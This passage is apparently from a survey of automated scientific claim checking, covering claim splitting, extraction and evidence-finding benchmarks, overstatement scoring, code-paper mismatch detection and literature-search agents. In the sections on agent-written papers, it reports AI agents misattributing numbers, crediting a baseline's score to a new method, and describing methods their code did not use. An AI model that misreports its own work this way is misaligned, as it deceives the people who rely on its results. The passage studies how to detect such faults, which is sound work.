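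### Sentences, short statements and triples compared

Hu, Ru and colleagues (2024) compare units of text most directly in *RefChecker*, which presents a system for finding unsupported statements in model output. They collected 2,100 responses from seven models, and human annotators judged about 11,000 triples from them against reference texts. Seven automated checkers then judged each response as a whole, by sentence, by short statement and by triple. If the reference contradicted any part of a response, the whole response counted as contradicted.

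Triples had the highest average F1, about 10 points above whole responses. Sentences scored 5 points above whole responses, and short statements scored 3.5 points below sentences, partly because the statements overlapped.

This is weaker evidence for using triples on papers than it looks. The responses came from general question answering and summarisation, and the checkers included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both now very old. The human annotators also judged triples, which may have favoured that format. Hu, Ru and colleagues themselves call triples potentially "overly restrictive". Their example is "Trump, president of, US", which was true in 2018 and false in 2022. Claims of "state of the art" benchmark results have the same problem, since they can become false within weeks.

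### When splitting helps a checker

Splitting a claim lets the checker examine one thing at a time, but it also creates more chances to make a mistake. If a checker accepts each sound part 95% of the time, its errors are independent, and a claim passes only when every part does, it will accept a sound four-part claim about 81% of the time (0.95⁴) and a sound nine-part claim about 63% of the time (0.95⁹).

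Whether splitting claims is worth the added cost seems to depend on the checker. *MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into two to four parts barely changed GPT-4's performance but cost two to four times as much. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) tested three splitting methods with several checkers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts.

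| Checker | Text | Unsplit | Split, by method |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore | claims from Wikipedia | 54.8% | 52.2% to 56.9% |
| MiniCheck-7B | claims from Wikipedia | 80.0% | 71.1% to 76.8% |
| MiniCheck-7B | ChatGPT answers | 56.8% | 56.3% to 59.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | ChatGPT answers | 65.3% | 57.9% to 67.3% |

Hu, Long and Wang conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and hurt strong ones. The Wikipedia rows fit this well, the others less so. Bad splits caused some of the damage. GPT-4o-mini's worst result came from a method that cut each answer into almost nine pieces on average, and having a model review and correct those pieces raised the accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0%. The typical faults were repeated or trivial pieces, vague references, changed meanings and missing links between parts. Missing links are especially dangerous in technical writing. For example, splitting "A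 is faster than B when memory is limited" into "A is faster than B" and "memory is limited" removes the condition from the first claim.

The effect of splitting a claim also depends on which evidence comes with each part. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 parts and had people mark the evidence for each part. Qwen3-14B scored an F1 of 0.56 on the unsplit rumours. It scored 0.63 when each part came with its own evidence, but only 0.59 when every part came with the full evidence. On another set of claims, MMM-Fact, splitting the claims and giving the full evidence with every part lowered the score from 0.76 to 0.69.

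The score rose to 0.63 only when the model received the correct human verdict on each part along with the matched evidence. With matched evidence alone, it was 0.55, slightly worse than without splitting. A real checker has to produce the verdicts itself, so 0.63 is closer to an upper limit than to an expected result.

There may be no single best size for a claim. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found that small checkers, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were most confident at different numbers of facts per claim, and one did best with two. Training a system to split claims to suit each checker raised accuracy by 12 percentage points on average. A splitting prompt that suits one model may therefore need retesting when a newer model replaces that one.

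Leaving compound claims whole can also cause errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a recurring error was to accept such a claim on evidence for only part of it. For technical papers, a reasonable compromise is to split a claim where its parts need different evidence, and to copy the shared conditions into every part.

### How accurately models extract claims

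Published extraction scores range from very good to poor, largely because the tests count different things. *Drift Inspector* (2026) extracts the contributions that language-processing papers announce in their abstracts. *Context Selection for Hypothesis and Statistical Evidence Extraction from Full-Text Scientific Articles* (2026) looks for a hypothesis and the statistics that support it.

| Test | Model and text | What counted as a claim | Result |
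|---|---|---|---|
| *Drift Inspector* | Qwen3-235B, abstracts | a contribution of the paper | three raters found 90.5%, 91.8% and 97.8% of 136 claims good |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Pro, paragraphs and abstracts | any single checkable statement | precision 0.69 and 0.63, recall 0.62 and 0.88, on two datasets |
| *Context Selection* | four models including Llama 3.2, full papers | one annotated hypothesis per paper, with its statistics | F1 of 0.26 to 0.45 for hypotheses and 0.18 to 0.36 for statistics |
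| Metropolitansky and Larson | GPT-4o with Claimify, Copilot answers | any verifiable statement | 99% of claims followed from the source; 88% of verifiable details covered |

The low scores are partly due to the scoring method. In *Context Selection*, a model loses precision when it extracts a real hypothesis that the annotators didn't mark. Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted a claim as correct only if a program rated it nearly identical in meaning to a reference claim. In one of their datasets, an older model, Llama 2, had written the reference claims. Such a program is also poor at detecting dropped hedges, since "A improves accuracy" and "A may improve accuracy" differ by only one word.

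The high scores also have limitations. *Drift Inspector* used three of its own authors as raters. By majority vote, they rejected all 44 bad claims planted among the real ones, but rating extracted claims can't show which claims the model missed. The most common faults they found were unsupported details and background presented as a contribution.

*VetScore* (2026), a checker for veterinary answers, comes closer to measuring changes of meaning. A manual review of 120 passages found problems in how the system had split 11 of them, including five slight shifts in meaning. Correcting the faulty splits changed the scores of those passages by 0.07 on average. That is a small effect on an overall score, but the shift in meaning would still matter to an author whose main claim was one of the five.

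Authors could remove some of the guesswork by publishing a small file with each paper, as Canedo (2026) proposes in *paper.json*. The file contains numbered claims and a list of things the paper does not claim. The second list addresses a common misreading, in which "method A works on dataset D" becomes "method A works". Canedo tried the format on five papers with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and says this is too few to measure an effect. Authors who overclaim in the abstract could also overclaim in the file.

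## Comparing claims and numbers with the paper's own evidence

Once a checker has a list of claims, it has to find the results behind each one, read them correctly, and judge whether the claim overstates them. The newest models are very good at reading a single table or figure, but finding all the relevant evidence in a full paper is harder. The largest test of how well models judge overstatement compares them mostly with other models.

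### Finding the evidence in a full paper

Papers often put a claim and its evidence pages apart. "Attention Is All You Need" (2017), which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models, states on its first page that its models translate better than earlier ones, but the supporting scores are on page 8.

*Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce CLAIM-BENCH, which tests whether models can link claims to evidence across a whole paper. Four PhD students chose 100 AI papers from 2024, each under 20 pages and without much mathematics, and marked 346 pairs of a main claim and a passage that supports it. Six models then had to find the claims and evidence in the same papers. Javaji and colleagues prompted them in three ways: with one prompt for everything, with separate prompts for claims and for evidence, and with a new evidence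 prompt for each claim.

The table gives each model's best scores. Precision here is the share of a model's passages that match ones the annotators marked, and recall is the share of marked passages that the model found.

| Model | Claims: precision, recall, F1 | Evidence: precision, recall, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.66, 0.57, 0.56 | 0.34, 0.69, 0.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62, 0.60, 0.59 | 0.33, 0.66, 0.42 |
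| Gemini-Exp-1114 | 0.48, 0.64, 0.54 | 0.30, 0.52, 0.40 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.60, 0.56, 0.58 | 0.42, 0.49, 0.45 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.39, 0.61, 0.48 | 0.31, 0.52, 0.39 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 0.40, 0.72, 0.50 | 0.25, 0.63, 0.35 |

GPT-4-Turbo had the best evidence score, but about two-thirds of the passages it returned matched nothing the annotators had marked. Some of those passages may have been valid, because the annotators marked only three or four per paper, so a second table supporting the same claim would count as an error. Prompting for each claim separately found more of the evidence but also added noise. For example, LLaMA-70B returned 659 pairs this way, nearly twice as many as the annotators had marked.

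Javaji and colleagues describe two main ways that models fail. Models link sentences that look like a claim and its evidence but don't belong together, and they miss results that are far from the claim. Models also rarely pick passages in which authors interpret their results. Such passages made up 13.9% of the evidence humans chose and less than 3% of what the models chose.

The CLAIM-BENCH paper slightly overstates one of its results. Javaji and colleagues report a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.81 on claims for GPT-4-Turbo, and call this an effective balance. A single run with those scores would have an F1 of about 0.74, but the highest F1 they report for any model is 0.59. The precision and recall are probably best cases from different prompting methods.

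All six models date from 2024, so these scores are a poor guide to current models. In *FactReview*, systems built on gpt-5.5 extracted claims from 60 papers with an F1 of about 0.84, but the test did not score links to evidence. Its annotators also started from a list that FactReview's own software had extracted, which may have raised the scores.

Finding one relevant passage is much easier than finding all of them. James and colleagues trained models to rank a paper's passages by their relevance to a claim. The model with the best rankings overall usually put a relevant passage at or near the top, but its top 20 passages contained only 48% of the evidence. A checker that reads only those 20 could confirm a claim from one supporting result and miss a table that qualifies the claim.

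### Reading a table or figure

*SciLens* splits the reading of evidence into small steps. In the invented claim that "method A has the lowest error on dataset D because it filters out noise", it treats the ranking as central and the explanation as background, since a table of errors can confirm only the ranking. For a table, it records the row, column header, value and unit that match each central part. For a figure, it works out which panel, axis, colour or line style represents each thing in the claim before reading values and trends. It accepts the claim if the evidence confirms every central part.

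*SciClaimEval* (2026), the test set that SciLens uses, pairs scientific claims with tables and figures from the same papers. Annotators checked each claim against its evidence, then altered copies of the evidence, for example by changing a number or swapping two labels in a legend. A checker passes a pair only if it marks the claim as supported by the original and refuted by the altered copy. With Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a small open model, the steps in SciLens raised the share of pairs passed from 55% to 63%. The increase was largest for figures, from 39% to 54%.

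Larger models do much better. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 passed 98% of the test pairs in August 2026, working from images alone. But the test's design gave the system help that someone checking a published table would not have, an altered copy to compare it with. Most claims appear twice with identical wording, so the system could group the two copies and mark the better-supported one "supported" and the other "refuted". On the development set, this raised the pass rate of a group of models from 72% to 93.5%, and the 98% result appears to rely on it too.

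Another problem is that the order of two images can affect how accurately a model compares them. When Claude Opus 4.8 chose which of two images supported a claim, it was right 97% of the time if the original came first and 82% if it came second.

Bao and colleagues attribute most of the remaining errors to wrong reference labels or to alterations that can't be seen in the image. If someone swaps two names in a legend, for example, the figure still looks consistent, and only another part of the paper can reveal the change. Bao and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 the four most relevant paragraphs along with the image. This corrected some errors but introduced others, so they used this version only to supplement the other models' scores.

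### Common forms of overclaim

A checker that reads every number correctly still has to decide whether the paper's wording is fair. The table gives invented examples of four common forms of overclaim.

| Form | Claim in the abstract | Evidence in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Wider scope | "Method A improves translation" | Tests on two pairs of European languages |
| Best case reported as typical | "A is ten times faster than B" | Ten times faster on one dataset, twice as fast in the median case |
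| Projection presented as result | "A handles a billion records" | Tests on up to a million records, and a curve extended from them |
| Omitted limitation | "A is as accurate as B" | An appendix shows that A fails on long inputs |

Each form calls for a different search. For scope, the checker can list the conditions a claim covers and cross off the ones the authors tested. For a best case, it needs the median or the full set of results. A projection counts as a result only if there is a measurement at the size stated in the claim. Omitted limitations are the hardest to catch because nothing in the claim points to them, so the checker has to read the appendix and the discussion of limitations for every claim. AutoVerifier reported all four forms in the quantum paper, with mixed accuracy.

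Authors can also overstate what kind of evidence they have. James and colleagues wrote several versions of one claim from a paper about embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent sentences. The evidence for every version was the same set of measurements and plots, which show embeddings moving toward the origin during training. Their best model scored each version from 0 (well stated) to 1 (clearly overstated).

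- Observations "suggest" that this movement is one of several dynamics at work: 0.1.
- "We find" that the embedding space moves toward the origin, with more areas better defined: 0.2.
- The analyses indicate a "consistent" inward movement, which "clarifies" under-represented regions: 0.6.
- "We formally prove" that training makes embeddings converge at the origin: 0.85.

The order is sensible, since plots are not a proof. But it is a weak test of sensitivity to tone alone, because the versions also differ in content. Converging at a point is a stronger mathematical claim than moving toward it, whatever verb introduces the claim.

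### Scoring overstatement

These scores come from RIGOURATE, which James and colleagues published in January 2026. They collected 872 machine-learning papers from two conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and kept only papers whose reviewers had all given the same overall score. Eight open models voted on which sentences in the abstracts and introductions were claims, which produced 10,641 claims. The models also voted on which passages, tables and figures supported each claim. Each model then scored the claims for overstatement, first from the paper alone and then again with each peer review as extra context. In the test set, the reference label for a claim is the average of all its scores.

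The reviews changed the scores only slightly. They raised the average by 0.028, and scores with and without reviews had a correlation of 0.79.

To validate the labels, two evaluators with PhD-level expertise each rated 30 claims on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between the automated scores and the human ratings was 0.62 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. James and colleagues call this substantial, but Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. With only 30 claims rated, agreement across the whole dataset could be well above or below 0.62.

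James and colleagues then tested how closely other models could match the labels. Their main measure is the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC):

CCC = 2*r*σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²)

Here *r* is the ordinary correlation between the model's scores and the labels, σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations, and μ₁ and μ₂ are their averages. A model that scores every claim too high by the same amount has *r* = 1 but a CCC below 1. The next table also gives the average distance between a model's score and the label.

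| Model | CCC | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, high reasoning effort | 0.493 | 0.204 |
| Ovis2-34B | 0.493 | 0.154 |
| DeepSeek-R1, text only | 0.463 | 0.201 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 0.347 | 0.161 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no extra training | 0.323 | 0.237 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the labels, text only | 0.529 | 0.156 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained on the labels, with images | 0.578 | 0.153 |

Training helped a lot, and adding images gave a small further improvement. The average error of 0.153 is still larger than the gap between the two most careful versions of the embedding claim, so small differences in score mean little. A low average error can also be misleading. InternVL3.5-38B has one of the lowest, but its poor CCC suggests that it gives most claims similar, middling scores.

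Because models supplied the labels, these results measure how closely one model agrees with the average of eight others. If all eight miss a limitation in an appendix, a checker that finds it loses points. Training on the labels can also teach a model the panel's tendencies along with the task. That may explain part of the trained Qwen model's lead, since a larger model from the same family was on the panel. James and colleagues found that removing any one model from the panel barely changed the average scores, so no single model had undue influence, but all eight could still miss the same things.

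The tested models date from 2025 or earlier. A current model may well judge wording better than the panel did, but a test based on the panel's labels could not show this. The scores are more useful for deciding which claims to read first, and James and colleagues advise treating a high score as a reason for closer human review, not for rejecting a paper.

### Which numbers can be compared

Arithmetic alone can reveal some numerical errors. If 20 people give whole-number ratings, the average can't be 3.48, because 20 × 3.48 is 69.6 and the ratings must add up to a whole number. Psychologists call this check the GRIM test. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a related tool, statcheck, recalculated about 250,000 p-values in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. RIGOURATE's training, development and test claims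 add up to 10,568, not the 10,641 it reports.

Comparing one result with another takes more care. FactReview, which runs a paper's code when it can, accepts a result as evidence about a claim only if

(d₁, m₁, θ₁) = (d₂, m₂, θ₂)

where *d* is the dataset, including which part of it, *m* is the metric and how to calculate it, and θ is the evaluated model. The subscript 1 marks the new result and 2 marks the claim. An accuracy of 91% on a validation set, for example, does not contradict a claim of 93% on the test set. Even when all three match, two results can differ by chance, so the checker also needs to know how much the number normally varies between runs.

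*FactReview* includes a case that uses both kinds of comparison, within a paper and against a rerun. The paper being checked presents a system that generates 3D city scenes from text, and it credits a component called Urban MLLM with the largest contribution to quality. It measures quality with FID (Fréchet inception distance), which compares generated images with reference images and is better when lower. In the paper's own ablation, an experiment that removes one component at a time, removing Urban MLLM raised FID by 4.49, but removing the texture enhancement raised it by 15.38. FactReview concluded that the claim needs a narrower scope.

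FactReview also ran the code twice and got FIDs of 392.46 and 390.18, against the reported 368.72. The reruns average 22.6 (6%) higher than the reported score but differ from each other by only 2.28. The reference images and the settings did not explain the gap. FactReview labelled the performance claim "Questioned", its status for a doubt that the authors might be able to resolve. That seems right, because two runs are too few to show how much the score normally varies.

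The gap is also larger than either effect in the ablation. If the ablation started from the reported 368.72, the version without texture enhancement scored about 384. Comparing that with a rerun of the full system, which scored about 391, would make it look as if removing the component improves the images. The ablation shows a component's effect only when both scores come from the same setup.

The paper also claimed that text instructions control the scene. FactReview gave the system the same objects with two different instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district". The code passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times because it chose them from a predefined list. A single model call without code execution had labelled the claim "Supported", while FactReview and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, labelled it "Questioned".

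Few papers allow this kind of check. Only 28 of the 300 papers in FactReview's test had code. FactReview set up 19 of them, completed at least one experiment for 14, and recovered the target number for 11. Three of those 11 failed the comparability rule, which left usable evidence for 8 papers.

### Papers and their code

A checker can also read the code without running it and look for places where it departs from the paper. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) collects 92 real mismatches from complaints on GitHub and published attempts to reproduce papers. In one mismatch, a paper describes scaling and shifting a layer's values by two learned quantities, but the code first squeezes both quantities into the range from 0 to 1, so anyone who built the method from the paper would get a different model.

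Baumgärtner and Gurevych divide mismatches into three types: the code does something different from the description, it includes an important step that the paper leaves out, or it lacks a step that the paper describes. They gave 22 models each paper with its code and asked them to list the mismatches. The best two, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 43 of the 92 real mismatches (46.7%). Models had particular trouble finding steps that the paper leaves out, which is understandable, since the paper has no sentence about them to check against the code. The top models' scores may be slightly too high because Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 helped to confirm the mismatches and wrote the reference descriptions.

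A checker that only reruns experiments would accept a report whose numbers reproduce, even if reading the code would show that it used a different method from the one described. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 96 reports written by AI agents, each with its code. The code reproduced the reported numbers for 33 of them, but in 8 of those cases it did not match the method described. One agent reported that a technique called propensity-feature augmentation reduced an error measure from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but its code used a different technique.

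Shen and colleagues built a system called ReAgent that does both, and its code reading caught 7 of the 8 cases. They compared it with Codex and with an existing audit method that they adapted. All three used GPT-5.4. By the researchers' reference labels, 28 of the 96 reports had at least one mismatch with their code and 68 had none. The published percentages for code reading correspond to these counts:

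| Checker | Faulty reports flagged (of 28) | False alarms (of 68) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAgent | 23 | 16 | 59% |
| Codex | 19 | 47 | 29% |
| Adapted audit method | 28 | 66 | 30% |

ReAgent is clearly the best of the three, but two in five of its warnings were false. Its accuracy was 78%, whereas a program that never reports a mismatch would be right 71% of the time. The other two were less accurate than that program because they flagged most of the sound reports.

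Missing files can also prevent a check. Shen and colleagues had to exclude 92 of the original 188 reports, mostly because datasets or trained models were unavailable. ReAgent obtained an image-quality score of 30.66 instead of the reported 32.24, and traced the difference to a model file that was actually a web page. It labelled the claim "Blocked" rather than "Mismatched" because the intended experiment had never run.

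### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Papers written by agents can be checked unusually closely, because the agent's logs and result files can show where each number came from. In October 2026 Alfaqeeh and colleagues used such files from the benchmark *Into the Unknown*, in which nine agents each wrote papers on 15 research problems. A GPT-6 Astra judge had failed 114 of the 135 papers on research integrity. In one typical failure, the paper reported 400 rounds of training but the logs showed 320. In another, the paper reported ten repetitions of an experiment but the agent had run nine.

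Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand and found that most failures were misattributions, although commentators tend to call such failures fabrication. After they removed settings and extraction errors, 211 reported results remained. Of these, 158 were traceable to the right experiment, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to something else, and 6 were not in the files at all. The misattributed numbers included a standard deviation reported as an error rate, a baseline's score credited to the new method, and a "multiplier" of 1.57 that matched only a line recording a time of 1.57 seconds.

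Searching the files for the number is therefore almost useless as a check. It accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers, since most of them were somewhere in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program, with no language model in it, that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. If *C* is the set of words in the paper and *E* the set in the file entry, the score is

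*s* = |*C* ∩ *E*| / (√|*C* ∪ *E*| × √|*C*|)

The score is high when the two share many words and falls when either has many words that the other lacks. One paper gave an entropy of 0.8749 bits for half of a chain. The program matched it with 0.87487, labelled "half_chain_entropy_bits", with a score of 0.38. In another paper, an error of 0.1000 matched 24 entries, but the highest-scoring one was a configuration setting with a score of 0.11, just below the cutoff of 0.12.

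A good score can still be a coincidence when the files contain many similar numbers. The program therefore repeats the search with up to ten decoys, false values close to the real one. For 0.8749, these include 0.8747 and 0.8751. Under the strict setting, it certifies a number only if the score reaches the cutoff and beats every decoy's score.

Of the 85 numbers that the strict checker certified, 78 were traceable, a precision of 92%. On papers set aside for a final test, it was right on 27 of 29. It certified 1.3% of a further set of false values, compared with 18.9% for the word score without the decoy step. The decoy step did not improve precision on the labelled numbers, but it would matter if an agent had invented a value.

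The drawback is that the checker certifies only about a third of traceable numbers. More than half of the numbers it did not certify were traceable, so a missing certificate is not evidence of a mistake. The checker often missed these numbers because the sentence contained several results, which diluted the word overlap, or because a vaguely labelled log entry scored higher than the right one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 5.5 the text around each number and the three best-matching file entries. The next table compares the two methods on the 129 results they had not used for tuning, of which 94 were traceable.

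| Method | Numbers accepted | Traceable | Precision | Share of traceable numbers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict checker | 57 | 51 | 89% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 89% | 97% |
| Both accept | 52 | 51 | 98% | 54% |

Claude accepted nearly every traceable number, but it was also more likely than the strict checker to accept real numbers in the wrong place. Across all 211 results, Claude accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, and the strict checker accepted 7. Combining the two worked well because they rarely made the same mistakes. Requiring Claude's agreement removed five of the checker's six errors in this group without losing any traceable numbers. The 98% figure is based on 52 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 90% to 100%. Claude also received only entries that the program had retrieved, so the two methods are not fully independent.

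Judges that read whole papers can miss such problems. The benchmark's judge gave papers by Claude Opus 5.5 high marks for integrity, but the strict checker certified only 14% of their numbers, against 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the judge looked mainly at headline results, which Opus 5.5 usually reported correctly. Integrity verdicts also depend on the judge. When they had Opus 5.5 judge 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while the official judge had passed 6.

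Two members of the research team made the human labels. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers they both labelled, though only after one of them revised four labels to fit the written rules. The method also needs complete, machine-readable result files, which human authors seldom publish. A certificate only confirms where a number came from, so the checker will still trace a result correctly if the experiment used the wrong data.

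## Searching the literature and reaching a verdict

A checker has to search other publications to find out whether another laboratory ran the same experiment and got a different result. Because it can't know in advance how many publications it will need, most agents search repeatedly. In October 2026, Ai and colleagues published ProClaim, an agent that works this way, and reported results for it and several rivals on their test set, ProClaim-eval.

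### The search loop

Ai and colleagues write the loop as

*s*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*s*ₜ, *R*(*c*, *s*ₜ))

Here *c* is the claim and *s*ₜ is the agent's record of evidence after *t* rounds. *R* is the search, which depends on what the record already contains, and *U* adds the new findings to the record. One claim in the test set is "CSK directly activates SRC", where CSK and SRC are proteins. ProClaim would handle it as follows:

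1. **Search.** The agent splits the claim into one to five parts, lists other names for the proteins, and sends queries to PubMed and to Semantic Scholar, an index that covers all fields.
2. **Extract.** A smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B, reads each paper, in full if it can get a copy, and writes each relevant fact as one sentence. It labels the fact as supporting, refuting or neutral. A report that CSK switches SRC off would be refuting.
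3. **Record.** A program saves the facts in a file, each with its source, and drops papers that yielded only neutral facts.
4. **Judge.** A separate judge scores the record from 0 to 1 for whether it is enough to settle the claim.
5. **Decide or continue.** At 0.8 or above, the agent gives its verdict. Below that, it works out what is missing and searches for it, for up to four rounds.

The judge in step 4 is a small neural network trained on the 279 claims of SciFact-Open. It doesn't read the papers. It receives ten measures of the record, such as how closely the papers match the claim, how many seem to contradict it and how often other papers cite them. The team wanted it to be satisfied only by clear and unanimous evidence, but their training labels are more lenient than that. They treat a record as conflicting only if

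min(*N*ₛ, *N*ᵣ) / (*N*ₛ + *N*ᵣ) ≥ 0.5

where *N*ₛ and *N*ᵣ are the numbers of supporting and refuting papers. Only an exact tie meets this condition. Five papers for a claim and four against give 4/9, or 0.44, so the judge learned to regard that record as settled.

On a sample of 200 claims, ProClaim's verdicts matched the reference labels 77% of the time with this judge and about 76% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. The match rate was about 70% with a judge that returned random scores and 65% when the agent was told to use all four rounds. A good judge therefore helps, but part of its advantage over always using four rounds may come from stopping before extra papers make the verdict worse.

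One of ProClaim's search tools could bias the evidence toward supporting the claim. It searches Semantic Scholar for papers similar to those already found, using the supporting papers as positive examples and the purely refuting ones as negative examples. The stated aim is to avoid irrelevant results, but a paper that refutes the claim is highly relevant. An agent that finds one such paper early could miss others. Ai and colleagues did not measure this effect.

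Repeated searching also takes more model calls and doesn't always help. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* compared single and repeated searches on 293 general claims, using Qwen 3.5 9B. When the collections were small enough for one search to find nearly all the evidence, repeated searching took two to nine times as many model calls without a consistent gain. In collections of millions of passages, accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and repeated searching did not recover the loss. In the small Wikipedia collections, about half of one agent's investigations ended because it repeated an earlier action.

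The results on ProClaim-eval are more favourable to repeated searching. On one group of 305 claims, Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdicts matched 48% of the labels after a single search for five abstracts, and 70% when it ran as a simple agent that searched repeatedly. Sonnet is a much stronger model than Qwen 3.5 9B and may be better at writing a second query that differs usefully from the first.

### Abstracts, full texts and extracted facts

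Once an agent has found the right papers, it can read their abstracts, their full texts or facts extracted from them. Ai and colleagues compared these forms by giving Sonnet 4.6 the same papers in each, again for 200 claims.

| What the model read | Agreement, all 200 claims | Agreement, 40 nuclear physics claims |
|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 65% | 28% |
| Full texts where available | 70% | 38% |
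| Extracted facts | 77% | 50% |

The facts came from full texts where the agent could get them, so the table is not evidence that abstracts work better. It suggests that an agent should read the whole paper but pass on only what is relevant to the claim. However, extracted facts, like extracted claims, can omit the conditions under which they hold.

A model can judge a claim less accurately from a few passages of a paper's full text than from its abstract. In *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had GPT-4 draw 7,033 claims from papers on language technology, some written to contradict their source paper, and tested older open models on them. Qwen 2.5 72B judged 85% of the claims correctly from the source paper's abstract, but only 70% from the three sentences in the paper that a search program rated closest to the claim. When the program had to search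 all 597 papers without being given the source, the model's accuracy was 75% with either abstracts or selected sentences.

This comparison favors abstracts because the human reviewers checked the claims against abstracts to save time. They found evidence in the abstracts for just over 60% of the claims. A checker that reads only abstracts would have to guess or abstain on the rest.

A better search tool can partly make up for a simple checker. *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026) describes a tool that turns a question into up to seven queries for Europe PMC, a life-sciences index, and returns individual sentences from the papers it finds. On an earlier, 419-claim version of ProClaim-eval, the tool raised agreement from 51% to 66% for a checker consisting of one Sonnet 4.6 prompt. Agreement for ProClaim rose from 75% to 80%, but this gain may not come from search alone, because the team also had to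 change how the agent extracted and judged facts.

### Independent sources

Agents usually measure the amount of evidence by counting papers. ProClaim's judge sends the agent back to search if it has fewer than three papers, except in the last round. An older agent, PaperQA2, had instructions to answer once it had "five or more pieces of evidence from multiple sources", or after a few attempts.

Neither rule requires the papers to be independent. An original report, a follow-up that reuses its data and a review that cites both are three papers about one experiment. Suppose, for illustration, that each experiment has a 10% chance of giving a misleading result. Three independent experiments would all mislead 0.1% of the time (0.1³), but three papers about one experiment would all mislead 10% of the time.

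ProClaim records which paper each fact came from. Its judge uses citations, journal impact and the age of the papers, but not whether they share authors or data. PaperQA2 could also follow citations from the best papers it found, keeping works linked to at least a third of them. This is a good way to find relevant work, but it favours papers from a group of researchers who cite each other. It would be safer to record the experiment behind each fact and count experiments instead of papers.

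Curators also have trouble finding published evidence against a claim. Ai and colleagues required at least five papers before labelling a claim about gene regulation as supported, but most of the gene-regulation claims they labelled as refuted rest on a single paper, because researchers seldom publish findings that one gene does not regulate another.

### PaperQA2's search for contradictions

*Language Agents Achieve Superhuman Synthesis of Scientific Knowledge* (Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues, September 2024) describes the first large search by an agent for contradictions in the literature. The agent was PaperQA2, from the non-profit laboratory FutureHouse. It used GPT-4 Turbo to decide when to search for papers, follow citations, gather evidence and write an answer. To gather evidence, it picked the 30 passages closest to the question, had a model summarize each one and score its relevance,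 and kept the best summaries.

For the contradiction search, a model first listed the claims in a paper. PaperQA2 then searched the literature for each claim and rated the claim from 0 to 10, where 5 meant a lack of evidence and 8 or more meant a contradiction. In one contradiction it found, a 2010 study linked high levels of the protein LEF1 in colorectal cancer to longer survival, but a study published a year later linked them to shorter survival. The search does not establish which of two conflicting papers is right.

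The team ran the system on 93 randomly chosen biology papers with 3,180 claims. It reported contradictions for 6.85% of the claims, or 2.34 per paper. Experts reviewed 100 of these and agreed with 70%, which gives an estimated 1.64 confirmed contradictions per paper. They agreed with the system's ratings of 8 as often as with its stronger ratings of 9 or 10.

Skarlinski and colleagues call 1.64 a lower bound, but it could be too high for two reasons. First, the experts had read the system's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Second, when experts judged other claims using the same 15 passages as the system but without seeing its reasoning, they agreed with the system on only 60.4% of claims, compared with 75.5% agreement among themselves.

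The other reason comes from an earlier test on statements that the team had made half true and half false. The system wrongly reported a contradiction for 7% of the true statements. If it did the same on published papers, false alarms alone could account for the 6.85% of claims it flagged. The experts' 70% implies a false-alarm rate nearer 2%. The rate may have been lower on ordinary papers, but the two results are hard to reconcile. The same test implies a recall of about 53%, so the system missed almost half of the contradictions.

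Given 42 invented findings that, as far as the team knew, nobody had reported, the system correctly chose "lack of evidence" 98% of the time. Several later systems were much worse at recognizing when they had found nothing.

### What ProClaim-eval measures

ProClaim-eval has 718 claims from five expert-curated databases. None of the databases contains verdicts on claims, so Ai and colleagues derived the reference labels from the curators' decisions.

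| Database and subject | Supported / refuted | Basis for "supported" | Basis for "refuted" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConnectomeDB, signals between cells | 184 / 121 | added in 2025, with at least two publications | in the 2020 release, later rejected for a specific reason |
| SIGNOR, effects of one protein on another | 38 / 63 | experts confirmed the effect | curators removed it, or the claim reverses a confirmed effect |
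| ExTRI, gene regulation | 49 / 76 | at least five papers agree | every sentence the curators read denies it |
| NASA Exoplanet Archive | 55 / 47 | planet confirmed in 2024 or later, with at least two publications | planet later refuted, or a false positive |
| NUBASE, long-lived excited states of nuclei | 77 / 8 | state measured, discovered in 2015 or later | state reported, then shown not to exist |

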